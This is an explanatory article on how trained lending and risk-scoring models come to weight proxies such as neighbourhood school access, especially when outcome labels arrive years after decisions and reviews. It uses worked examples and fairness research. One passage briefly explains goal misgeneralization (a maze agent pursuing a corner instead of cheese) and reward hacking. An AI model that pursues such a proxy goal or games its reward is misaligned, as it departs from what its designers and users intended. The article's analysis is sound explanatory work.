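# Can a decision model learn proxy objectives from long-run outcome data without anyone choosing them?

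## What are outcome data, review cycles and proxy objectives?

A decision model is a trained system whose score or choice decides, or helps decide, what happens to a person. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and judges look at their risk scores before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such pretrial scores.

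Developers train these models on records of earlier people and how things turned out for them. Much of the resulting rule comes from the data rather than from anyone's instructions, so it can depend on facts that nobody named as a reason for the decision, such as a person's neighbourhood. Lawyers and computer scientists have mostly treated this as a problem of discrimination. AI safety researchers have a related worry about systems that pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. The two groups use the word "proxy" differently.

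### How training works

Credit scoring is an early large-scale case. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), it emerged in the late 1950s to support lending by large retail stores and finance companies. The alternative was a loan officer's judgement, which often treated criteria as separate hurdles, so an applicant whose debts were too high for their income could be rejected for that alone. A scoring system weighs many facts together, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. For example, a good postcode can make up for a low bank balance if the system gives weight to postcodes.

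The weights come from past cases. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) describes an actuary who gathers records on people whom a parole board released years ago. Each record has inputs, such as age and education, and an outcome label, the recorded result that the model will learn to predict. In this example, the label is whether a court convicted the person again within five years. The inputs have to be things the board can know on the day it decides, while the label becomes available five years later.

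Next the builder picks a form for the rule, for example a weighted sum of the inputs:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The builder also picks an error measure, such as the average of (y − ŷ)² over the past cases, where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. A training algorithm then changes the weights until the error stops falling. The quantity that training pushes up or down, here the squared error, is the training objective. The Federal Reserve describes credit-score builders creating hundreds of candidate inputs from credit records and keeping only the best predictors, with a traditional rule of thumb that the sample should contain at least 1,500 defaults.

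Training produces a model that gives each person a score. The score estimates the person's true risk, which Liu and colleagues write as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance of the outcome given the person's inputs x. To turn scores into decisions, the institution picks a threshold t and treats people above it differently from people below it. The threshold may come from a budget, or from weighing one kind of mistake against the other.

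Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, call this predictive optimization and contrast it with the older way of making rules. A traditional admissions committee debates what should count and how much, while one that adopts predictive optimization mostly debates what to predict, such as the grades applicants would get if admitted. The weights are then whichever ones predict that outcome most accurately. People can still remove an input, but nobody has to decide how much an essay should count relative to a maths mark.

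Outcome data are also incomplete, because a label exists only where someone had the chance to produce one. In *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, the US credit-scoring company FICO looked at people who had debt collections or adverse public records on file but no earlier credit accounts. Only 18.8% had any repayment behaviour to classify over the following 24 months. FICO thought this minority was probably atypical, since a lender had already checked and approved them.

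### Outcome horizons and review cycles

The outcome horizon is the time between a decision and the recording of its outcome label. In lending it is usually short. To build its score, FICO takes inputs from a person's credit file on one date and uses the same file 24 months later to classify the person as a good or bad payer. Conventional credit scores have the same two-year horizon, according to *Credit Scores* (2024), and treat a payment 90 or more days late as the bad outcome. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses a default label for retail borrowers of the Danish lender Nykredit that covers only the next 12 months, in line with bank capital rules.

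The delay before outcomes are known varies widely between fields. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that in many working systems, labels are too expensive to collect or never arrive.

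A review cycle is the interval at which people check whether a deployed model is working as intended. It need not match the outcome horizon, and US bank regulators prescribe no fixed interval in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The most direct check is to compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, which nobody can do until those outcomes occur. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period.

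Suppose that a public lender (an invented one) reviews its model every year, and that its outcome label takes ten years to arrive.

| Time | What happens | Loans decided by this model whose outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|
| Year −10 and before | Earlier applicants get loans, and their details go on file | The model doesn't exist yet |
| Year 0 | The lender trains the model on those applicants and starts using it | None |
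| Year 1 | First review | None |
| Year 5 | Fifth review | None |
| Year 9 | Ninth review | None |
| Year 10 | Tenth review | Those from year 0 |
| Year 19 | Nineteenth review | Those from years 0 to 9 |

The model goes through nine reviews before anyone learns how any of its decisions turned out. Even the most recent people in the training data applied ten years before the model went into use. Reviewers can look at other measures in the meantime, such as missed payments, but a missed payment in year 2 is a different label from the one the model was trained on.

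### Three things called a proxy

A proxy variable is an input that carries information about something else, which in the discrimination literature is usually a protected trait. For example, if a lender removes race from its data but keeps postcode, the postcode in a segregated city still carries much of the same information.

Tschantz surveyed how writers use the term "proxy" and found that they use it to make different kinds of claims. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about an association in the world, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about the model. He calls the underlying relationships capacity and use, respectively.

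Capacity is how accurately the input could recreate the trait, and it depends on which population is considered. Tschantz imagines an input whose link with the trait is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring tool that uses this input to the whole world, but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it isn't obvious whether the tool contains a proxy.

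Use is causal: the input has to help bring about the model's output. One way to pin this down, which Tschantz generalises from work by Anupam Datta and colleagues, is to hold every other input fixed and change only the suspect one. Write m for the model, p and p′ for two values of the suspect input, and x′ for all the rest. The model uses the input if

m(x′, p) ≠ m(x′, p′)

for at least one choice of values. This is the simplest form of a counterfactual test. It can miss indirect routes, for instance where the suspect input affects another input and the model reads only that other one.

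An input that has the capacity to reveal a trait, and that a model uses, isn't always a proxy for that trait. Suppose a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The gene variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test has some capacity to reveal race, and the model uses the test. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, and he seems right, because the variant is much more closely related to the disease than race is. To be a proxy for race, the test would also have to be used because of its link to race.

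The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz build that into their definition. As Tschantz reads them, proxy discrimination happens when the input is useful at least partly because of its link with the protected trait. In the clearest case, an analyst who already knows the trait learns nothing more about the outcome from the input. A standard algorithm will pick up such an input because it improves accuracy, even if nobody intends it to. Tschantz himself does not settle on a single definition, and concludes that the term covers several related concerns.

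"Proxy" also has another meaning, which need not involve protected traits. In this sense, a proxy stands in for the intended criterion, the quality that the people responsible meant to base the decision on. Tschantz cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's example of a firm that hires from the top 10% of a law school class because it wants effective lawyers. Class rank is an input that stands in for effectiveness.

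A label can be a stand-in too. The parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its records contain only convictions, and courts miss some offenders and convict some innocent people. Tschantz accepts that this could be called proxying but treats it as a separate subject. Other writers treat it as central. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) classes it as target misalignment. Liu and colleagues give the example of health programmes that choose patients by predicted medical cost, because billing records contain costs and the programmes assume that cost tracks need. Barocas and colleagues call such labels targets of convenience.

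In AI safety, a proxy replaces a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to search mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for that corner would do almost as well as one that looks for cheese, so training does little to correct it. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still runs the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

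"Go to the corner" is then a proxy objective, a goal that a trained system in effect pursues instead of the intended one because the two coincided in training. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as the agent optimising a reward that already differs from the true one. The mouse's failure is goal misgeneralization because its reward was for cheese, as intended.

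### A lender, two inputs and a ten-year label

The invented lender can now have some details. It scores applicants for home loans, and the intended criterion is ability to repay. The outcome label is the applicant's financial position ten years on. For each applicant the lender records two inputs:

- S, the applicant's present financial position
- N, school access in the applicant's neighbourhood

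The lender standardises S and N, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. For simplicity, S and N are uncorrelated. That's unrealistic, since richer people tend to live near better schools, but it means that if N ends up with a weight, it can't be because N was standing in for S. Nobody at the lender has said that N should count.

The score is a weighted sum, w_S·S + w_N·N. Suppose two applicants have identical finances today (S = 0.5), but one lives where school access is good (N = 1) and the other where it is poor (N = −1). Let w_S be 0.6 and the threshold 0.2, both made-up figures. If w_N is 0, both applicants score 0.3 and get the loan. If w_N is 0.4, they score 0.7 and −0.1, and only the first gets it.

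This one small model could contain every kind of proxy. N may carry information about race or family wealth, which would give it capacity in Tschantz's sense. The ten-year label is an imprecise stand-in for ability to repay, because a nurse who never misses a payment may be in a modest financial position after ten years, while an heir who pays late may be in a strong one. If the model consistently favours applicants from places with good schools, somebody might describe it as pursuing neighbourhood advantage instead of ability to repay, much as the mouse pursues the corner.

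Whether that description is fair depends on several questions that are easy to confuse. Can training give N a weight when nobody asked for one? Does a ten-year label make this more likely than a one-year label would, or only harder to detect? If N has a weight, is that weight an objective or just a number in a formula? Is it right to say nobody chose the weight, given that people chose the label and put N in the records? And what could an outsider measure to distinguish this lender from one whose managers wanted N to count? Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. For example, N could have a large weight that nobody intended, and it might still be wrong to call that weight an objective.

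## How does a model come to weight neighbourhood or school when nobody asked it to?

A training algorithm has no information about what its inputs mean, so it gives weight to any input that lowers the prediction error, given the other inputs already in the model. The invented lender's school-access variable, N, can get a weight this way even if schools have no effect on anyone's finances.

### A variable missing from the file

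Suppose that an applicant's financial position after ten years, Y, depends on their present finances S, their family's wealth W, and luck:

Y = 0.6·S + 0.5·W + luck

Family wealth, which the lender doesn't record, might matter because parents help with a deposit or cover a bad month. N isn't in the equation, so moving a good school closer to somebody wouldn't improve their finances. But wealthier families tend to live near better schools, and in this example N and W have a correlation of 0.8. S is unrelated to both. Every variable, including Y, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

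A model that uses only S will settle on a weight of 0.6, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.64. Its mistakes have a pattern, though. People from areas with good schools tend to end up richer than it predicts, because their families tend to be wealthy, and people from areas with poor schools tend to end up poorer. Giving N a positive weight corrects some of this. The error becomes 0.64 − 0.8·w_N + w_N², which works out as follows:

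| Weight on N | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |

The algorithm settles on a weight of 0.4 for N, which is the effect of wealth (0.5) times the correlation between wealth and N (0.8). With that weight, the lender approved one of two applicants with identical finances and refused the other. This happened without anyone thinking about schools, because the lender kept N in the file and left W out.

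Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear model trained on squared error, with plenty of data, the weight on N is

w_N = β_N + β_W·δ

Here β_N is N's own effect on the outcome, β_W is the effect of the missing variable, W, and δ is the weight N would get in the best linear prediction of W from the recorded inputs. If several variables are missing, each adds a β·δ term. So N gets a weight of zero only if it has no effect and doesn't help predict the missing variables, or if the terms happen to cancel.

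The results depend little on the assumption that S is unrelated to N and W. If S had a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, δ would be 0.73 and the weight on N would be 0.37.

"Bias" is a slightly misleading word here. A weight of 0.4 is wrong as an estimate of what schools do for people, but it is the best weight for predicting Y from S and N, and the lender asked only for prediction. More data won't change it, but recording W would. N's weight would then drop to zero, and W would get 0.5. This requires a good measure of wealth. If the lender used an estimate that had a correlation of 0.9 with real family wealth and errors unrelated to N, N would still get a weight of about 0.16.

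### How training can widen a gap between groups

The lender's model is linear and uses a single error measure. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) study more generally when the best possible predictor will show a bigger gap between two groups than the labels do.

Ashurst and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the list into a graph. They include the training set-up in the same graph, with nodes for the label Y, the prediction Ŷ and the loss, which measures the error. The arrows into Ŷ come from the predictor's inputs. A sensitive attribute A, such as gender, can be in the graph without being one of those inputs.

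They measure the gap in any variable V as the difference between the two groups' averages:

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

Introduced total variation is how much larger the gap is in the predictions than in the labels:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

In their first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, and its only input is whether each applicant studied maths or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied maths. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

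If the builder trains with squared error, the best prediction for each applicant is their chance of passing, 0.51 or 0.49. The gap between the average predictions for men and women is 0.012, the same as in the labels. If the builder switches to zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, each prediction must be a flat pass or fail. The best predictor then passes every maths graduate and fails every statistics graduate. It passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the gap is 0.6. Changing only the error measure, with the same applicants, labels and input, has multiplied the gap by fifty.

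Theorem 11 in the paper gives the condition under which a graph allows this. A requisite feature is an input that can still carry information about the label once the predictor has all its other inputs. A graph is compatible with introduced total variation in every optimal predictor if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to A, meaning there is an open path between the two along which dependence can travel. In other words, an input has to be both useful and associated with the group. The lender's N is useful as long as W is missing, and in a segregated city it would also be associated with race.

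That condition is easy to meet, but it means only that some set of numbers on the graph would widen the gap. To see how often the gap widens, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the condition. Under zero-one loss, 20% had an ITV above 0.01. That percentage depends on how they generated the models, so it isn't an estimate for real lenders or employers.

#### Giving the model the sensitive attribute

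A sensible loss doesn't always solve the problem, even though squared error did no harm in the hiring example. Ashurst and colleagues call a loss P-admissible if the best prediction under it is the expected value of the label. Squared error and cross-entropy, another common loss, both qualify. Their Theorem 13 shows that, with such a loss, introduced variation also requires that A isn't an input and that knowing A would still help to predict the label.

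In their example, men and women on a music course have equal aptitude and pass the final exam at equal rates, so the labels contain no gap. The model predicts the exam result from an earlier test that is harder on women: all men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Under squared error, the best model predicts 0.905 for anyone who passed the early test and about 0.1 for anyone who failed. More women fail, so their average prediction is 0.04 lower than men's. If the model also used gender, it could account for women who failed the early test being more likely to be good musicians than men who failed it. The prediction for those women would rise to 0.14, and the gap between the averages would vanish.

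In general, if A is one of the inputs and the loss is P-admissible, an optimal predictor has no introduced total variation (ITV). Similarly, the lender's model gives N no weight once W is on file. Among random models that met the stricter condition, where A is missing and would help prediction, 16% had an ITV above 0.01.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern when they audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs, which excluded race and gender. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender, which the platform had estimated from borrowers' names, corrected both errors but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AUC, the chance that a model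 ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, went from 0.665 to 0.667.

This isn't a general solution, for several reasons. Coots and colleagues say that US lenders could not legally use the corrected model. They also estimate that approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers, who might expect a fairness measure to help them, and rise by 1.5 points for women.

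The guarantee is that the model adds nothing to the gap in the labels, so it will reproduce any gap they already have. In the lender example, when the model has to rely on N, a one-unit difference in family wealth changes the average score by 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8). Once the model has W itself, the same difference changes the score by 0.5. Recording wealth removes the weight on neighbourhood but makes the loans depend more on wealth.

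The guarantee also covers group averages, not individuals. In the music example, the prediction for women who passed the early test falls from 0.905 to 0.903. The guarantee applies to optimal predictors, and a real model may be far from optimal if it has too little data or too simple a form.

It can also fail when somebody turns the score into a decision. A bank has to say yes or no, and cutting off a score at 0.5 brings back the zero-one case. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female ones. A model that knows only gender gives accurate scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and a cut-off at 0.5 then hires every man and no women. They split the resulting gap of 100 percentage points into 2 points inherited from past outcomes and 98 points from rounding the scores. In reoffending scores from Broward County, Florida, they found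 that rounding had a pronounced effect on the racial gap along each of the causal routes they examined. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting each person at random, with a probability equal to their score, would avoid the problem, though a mortgage lender probably wouldn't do that.

#### A degree that loses marks for no reason of its own

Another example from Ashurst and colleagues shows that a gap between groups can also shrink while the model picks up a proxy. Human reviewers score CVs and give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree. They also unfairly add a point for men and take one off for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates, and women make up 80% of the statistics graduates. A model that sees only the degree and learns to predict the reviewers' scores will give maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4.

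None of the reviewers preferred maths. The same omitted-variable calculation explains the model's preference for it, with gender as the missing variable and the degree in place of N. The gap between men and women is 2 points in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's, so ITV is −1.28, and someone who checked only that number would think the model was an improvement. To catch such cases, the paper proposes comparing the effect of gender through one particular route in the reviewers' scores and the model's. Here, the effect through the choice of degree is zero in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's.

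A model can learn a proxy even when the missing variable is unobjectionable. If the reviewers rewarded coding experience instead, and more men had it, the model would still mark down statistics. Something similar could happen at the lender. Someone might think it reasonable for family wealth to count towards a loan, but still not want an applicant with wealthy parents to lose points for living near a bad school.

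### Why not just delete the variable?

If the lender removes N from the file, other inputs may still carry the same information, as a postcode can after a lender removes race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that leaving out demographics is generally not enough for fairness. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give the fullest version of the argument in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*.

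They call a trait directly predictive if it carries information about the outcome that no permitted data in the model captures more directly. They argue that when the law bars a model from using such a trait, it is "virtually inevitable" that the model will use substitutes. Barring the trait leaves a pattern in the model's errors, just as leaving out W did, and any input that matches the pattern will get weight. They write of AIs "seeking out" proxies, with the phrase in quotation marks, but this process involves no search for the forbidden trait.

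In one example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group about testing for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry a variant, so it would probably stop being useful if the model had everyone's genetic results. Without genetic results or family history, the model may still infer some of the same information from people's spending, television viewing and location.

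Prince and Schwarcz describe three ways in which a barred trait can be predictive:

- It causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest case, and a model without the genetic test could use visits to a support group's website.
- It stands in for a cause that is hard to measure. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on care. In-car sensors that record sudden stops may change that.
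- It stands in for a cause that is easy to measure but isn't in the file. If a job needs tall people and the file doesn't include height, a model might use Netflix viewing to infer sex, and sex to infer height.

They don't think substitution is inevitable in the height case, because the employer can add height to the file. Deleting data instead would leave the model to estimate height from something else.

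#### What deletion does to the lender's model

Suppose the lender deletes N, but the file contains two other inputs that nobody has thought much about, say the applicant's phone contract and where they buy groceries. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with W. They are related to each other only through W, and neither is related to S. In general, the best combination of k such inputs, each with correlation r, tracks W with a correlation of

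√( k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·r²) )

For two inputs at 0.6 this gives 0.73, compared with 0.80 for N alone. Three give 0.79 and four give 0.83, so four weaker inputs together are better than N, which the lender deleted. The file contains the same information several times over, which is often called redundant encoding.

With two inputs, each gets a weight of about 0.22, and the model's error rises from 0.48 to 0.51. Deleting N cuts the average score gap between an area with good schools (N = 1) and one with poor schools (N = −1) from 0.80 to 0.42, which removes about half of the disadvantage people face because of where they live. But the effect of a one-unit difference in family wealth only falls from 0.32 to 0.26, so deletion does little about inherited wealth. The model also now depends on phone contracts and groceries, and that dependence would be harder to spot or to explain to a rejected applicant.

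Real applicant files contain many variables that a model could use as proxies. *Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) describes a car-loan company that went from using a handful of applicant characteristics to 2,700, and other lenders that use applicants' schools, grades and test scores. Gillis argues that an algorithm can infer a protected trait from such data better than from classic proxies like zip codes, so she thinks a rule that bans zip codes fails to address the problem.

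#### Evidence on removal

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the US lending company Upstart, used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sharma's test flagged educational attainment as a proxy because having little schooling was associated with membership of one racial category. Deleting it lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. Education is an obvious predictor of income, so presumably the remaining inputs already contained most of its information about income. The result doesn't show that those inputs could also be used to reconstruct race, and it comes from deleting schooling rather than a postcode.

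A lender also has to know which inputs to delete, and an input's correlation with group membership is a poor guide. In one of Sharma's simulations, 20% of people belonged to a particular group, but within one narrow range of an input, 91% did. The input's overall correlation with group membership was 0.02. A lender that deleted every highly correlated input would keep this one, and a flexible model could still use it to identify members of the group. Sharma's test catches this input, but it examines inputs one at a time, so it could miss a pair like the phone contract and the groceries.

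The loan audit by Coots and colleagues gives reason to doubt that complete substitution is "inevitable". Their model had the platform's full set of risk inputs but not race or gender, and it made systematic errors about Black borrowers and women until the researchers added those two traits. Adding them would have changed nothing if the other inputs had fully stood in for them. Partial substitution is still possible, and the audit wasn't designed to measure it. The theoretical argument requires only that substitutes exist and carry some of the missing information, and how much they carry depends on the file.

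A more ambitious approach than deleting inputs is to remove demographic information from everything the model computes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested this on classification tasks with simulated differences between groups. Complete removal conflicted with most popular fairness criteria whenever the trait and the outcome were related, and it could create new bias. Earlier studies that reported benefits may have done so because their methods left some of the information in. The paper recommends reducing demographic information to the smallest amount that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

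### Does the neighbourhood cause the outcome or only mark it?

So far N has had no effect of its own. That was an assumption, and a debatable one, since better schools might well lead to better jobs. Consider two versions of the lender's world:

- Marker: Y = 0.6·S + 0.5·W + luck, where N has a correlation of 0.8 with W and does nothing itself.
- Cause: Y = 0.6·S + 0.4·N + luck, where family wealth has no effect except through where people live.

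The fitted weight on N is 0.4 in both versions. If the variables follow bell curves and luck varies a little more in the second version, the lender's records of S, N and Y will look the same in both. No algorithm could use those records to tell the two versions apart, however many applicants they covered. A mixture of the two would also fit. For example, N could have an effect of 0.2 and W an effect of 0.25, because 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 is also 0.4.

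*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) argues that a credit-scoring classifier can't separate the direct effect of zip code or education from an association that arises because a protected trait affects both that input and the borrower's circumstances. Prediction error is the same in either case, so training can't teach the model to distinguish them.

Recording W would help tell the two worlds apart, because N's weight would fall to zero in the marker world and stay at 0.4 in the cause world. But this works only if no other important variable is missing. If N kept a weight, it could still be a marker for another unrecorded variable, such as parents' education or contacts with local employers.

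The two worlds produce different outcomes when something changes. Suppose a city opens good schools in a poor district, and N rises there from −1 to 1. The lender's model adds 0.8 to the score of everyone in the district, and many of them now get loans. In the cause world, the higher scores are right because residents' finances improve over the following years. In the marker world, their families are no wealthier than before, so the new scores are too high. Prince and Schwarcz make a related point that insurers have reason to care about causes even when their predictions work on average. An insurer that relies on a correlation will misjudge some of its customers, and a competitor that knew the true cause could pick out the good risks among them.

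Finding that N was a cause would mean that the model's predictions held up after the schools changed. With a ten-year label, the lender would have to wait ten years after the first of the new loans to find out. Even then, N wouldn't be an intended criterion, because the lender never decided that applicants should be helped or hurt by their local schools.

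## What changes when outcomes arrive later than the reviews?

A long outcome horizon changes which inputs help to predict the label, so training produces different weights. It also makes reviewers wait longer to find out whether the predictions were right. The weights would differ even if nobody reviewed the model.

### How the horizon changes the weights

The lender's ten-year equation has so far been made up. To compare horizons, it's better to make up a rule for one year and work out what it implies for longer periods. Suppose that an applicant's finances change like this:

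S(t+1) = 0.8·S(t) + 0.1·N + noise

Each year people keep 80% of their financial advantage or disadvantage and get a small push from their neighbourhood. The noise covers everything unpredictable, such as losing a job. Applying the rule twice gives

S(t+2) = 0.64·S(t) + 0.18·N + noise

The weight on S has shrunk because only 80% of 80%, or 64%, is left after two years. The weight on N has grown because the second year's push of 0.1 is added to 80% of the first year's. After h years, the best weights are 0.8^h on S and 0.5·(1 − 0.8^h) on N.

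| Outcome horizon | Weight on S | Weight on N | Weight on N if it only marks family wealth | Weight on N if neighbourhoods change quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

S has eight times the weight of N with a one-year label, but N has about four times the weight of S with a ten-year label. The weights are equal when the label is set just before year five. Information about present finances goes out of date, while the neighbourhood keeps affecting the outcome in the same direction every year.

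This is enough to change decisions. The two applicants from earlier have the same finances (S = 0.5) but different school access (N = 1 and N = −1). A one-year model scores them 0.5 and 0.3, so both pass the threshold of 0.2. A ten-year model scores them 0.50 and −0.39, so only the first gets a loan. The lender's managers could hold the same views about neighbourhoods in both cases.

In the fourth column, schools have no effect. Family wealth, W, provides the yearly push of 0.1 instead, and N has a correlation of 0.8 with W. N's weight is 80% of what it was, but still grows with the horizon in the same way. So a weight that rises with the horizon isn't evidence that neighbourhoods cause anything.

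A longer horizon also makes the model less accurate. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. It depends on how S and N are related, and under this rule they can't stay uncorrelated, because people's finances drift towards whatever level their neighbourhood supports. In the long run their correlation would be 0.5. (This doesn't affect the weights if N is a cause. If N is a marker, its weights at one and ten years become 0.07 and 0.32.)

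In that long-run population, with N as a cause, R² falls from 0.73 at one year to 0.26 at ten. Deleting N would lower the one-year figure only to 0.72, but the ten-year figure to 0.11. A lender with a one-year label could therefore give up N and lose almost no predictive power, while a lender with a ten-year label would lose more than half.

### When the neighbourhood changes too

All this assumes that N stays the same for ten years, meaning that applicants don't move and their areas don't improve or decline. In the last column of the table, only half of a neighbourhood's advantage carries over from one year to the next, and the rest is new and unpredictable. N's weight then rises to 0.13 at two years and falls to 0.04 at ten, so the ten-year label gives N less weight than the one-year label does. N's weight still grows relative to S's, from an eighth to about a third, but never exceeds it.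 Under this rule, it would do so only if more than 70% of the neighbourhood's advantage carried over each year.

The result is also sensitive to the 0.8 assumed for the stability of people's finances. If finances were more stable, S would stay useful for longer and N's weight would overtake it later. The growth in N's weight is therefore more robust than the year in which it overtakes S, but both depend on how real finances and neighbourhoods behave.

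### Moving to Opportunity

The best evidence on whether neighbourhoods have effects that build up over time comes from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran in five large cities. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children, living in public or subsidised housing in very poor areas, and assigned them at random to three groups. The first group received vouchers towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. The second received ordinary vouchers without that restriction, and the third received no voucher. Because assignment was random, family wealth can't explain later differences between the groups, as it might for the lender's N.

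Earlier studies found that moving improved adults' mental and physical health but not their earnings, and an evaluation using data from 2008 and 2009 found no economic gains for the children. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records up to 2012, by which time more of the younger children had grown up. The table gives the effect of being offered a restricted voucher, whether or not the family used it.

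| Who | When earnings were measured | Effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 13 at the start | Ages 16 to 21 | −$31 (no detectable effect) |
| Children under 13 at the start | Age 24 and over | +$1,624 |
| Children aged 13 to 18 at the start | Age 24 and over | −$967 (no detectable effect) |
| Adults | 2008 to 2012 | −$354 (no detectable effect) |

Only 48% of the families with younger children used the restricted voucher. Chetty and colleagues estimated that children whose families used it earned $3,477 more a year, a gain equal to 31% of average earnings in the control group. When they ran the same regression on earnings at each age from 20 to 28, the younger children's gain rose sharply with age. As in the lender's table, the early label showed no detectable effect and the later one showed a substantial effect, in this case from the same neighbourhood difference. The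 mechanism is probably different, though. Many 20-year-olds are still studying or have only just started work, so their earnings aren't yet a good measure of how they will do.

The results for adults go against the lender's rule. Adults in the restricted-voucher group accumulated more extra time in less poor areas as the years passed, but the effect on their earnings stayed near zero for ten years. Home-loan applicants are adults, so these results don't support the version in which N causes their finances to improve. The marker version could still be right. Chetty and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which adults who had spent more years in low-poverty areas earned more, and they point out that unmeasured differences between people could explain this. A model trained on such records would give weight to the neighbourhood even if those differences were the explanation.

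The experiment also gives evidence on how long neighbourhood differences last. One year after assignment, younger children in the restricted-voucher group lived in areas with poverty rates 17 percentage points lower than those of the control group. The difference averaged 10 points over the years until they turned 18, because many control families left public housing and some voucher families moved back to poorer areas. If the gap had halved every year, it would have averaged about 3 points over ten years. These families' neighbourhoods changed far more slowly than in the last column of the lender's table.

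The experiment can settle only so much about N. It changed many things about a neighbourhood at once, including safety and the neighbours' education, and school quality improved much less than the neighbourhoods did. The estimate for younger children falls to $1,299 after adjusting for family characteristics. Chetty and colleagues also can't separate the benefit of more years in a better area from the possibility that moving is more disruptive for teenagers. All the families were poor, while a home lender's applicants mostly aren't.

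### How predictable are outcomes years ahead?

A model can learn a neighbourhood weight from long-run data only if the data contain predictive patterns. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), using a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest drew on a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

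The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A model with only four inputs did almost as well. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This suggests that background facts recorded at birth may still help predict outcomes 15 years later, although we can't tell from the contest how much each one contributed.

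In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended this to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a model with a single input was 0.01.

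Household income was an exception, with an R² of 0.53, which matters for the lender because its label is also financial. Under the lender's rule, R² after six years would be only 0.30, so the rule probably makes finances fade too fast. R² would be 0.53 if 92% carried over each year instead of 80%, with N's push reduced to 0.04 to keep its long-run weight at 0.5. The weights at ten years would then be 0.43 on S and 0.28 on N, and N wouldn't overtake S until about year 13. The comparison is rough, because Cantrell and colleagues used far more than two inputs and a different population, but it suggests that a ten-year label could make N important without making it dominant.

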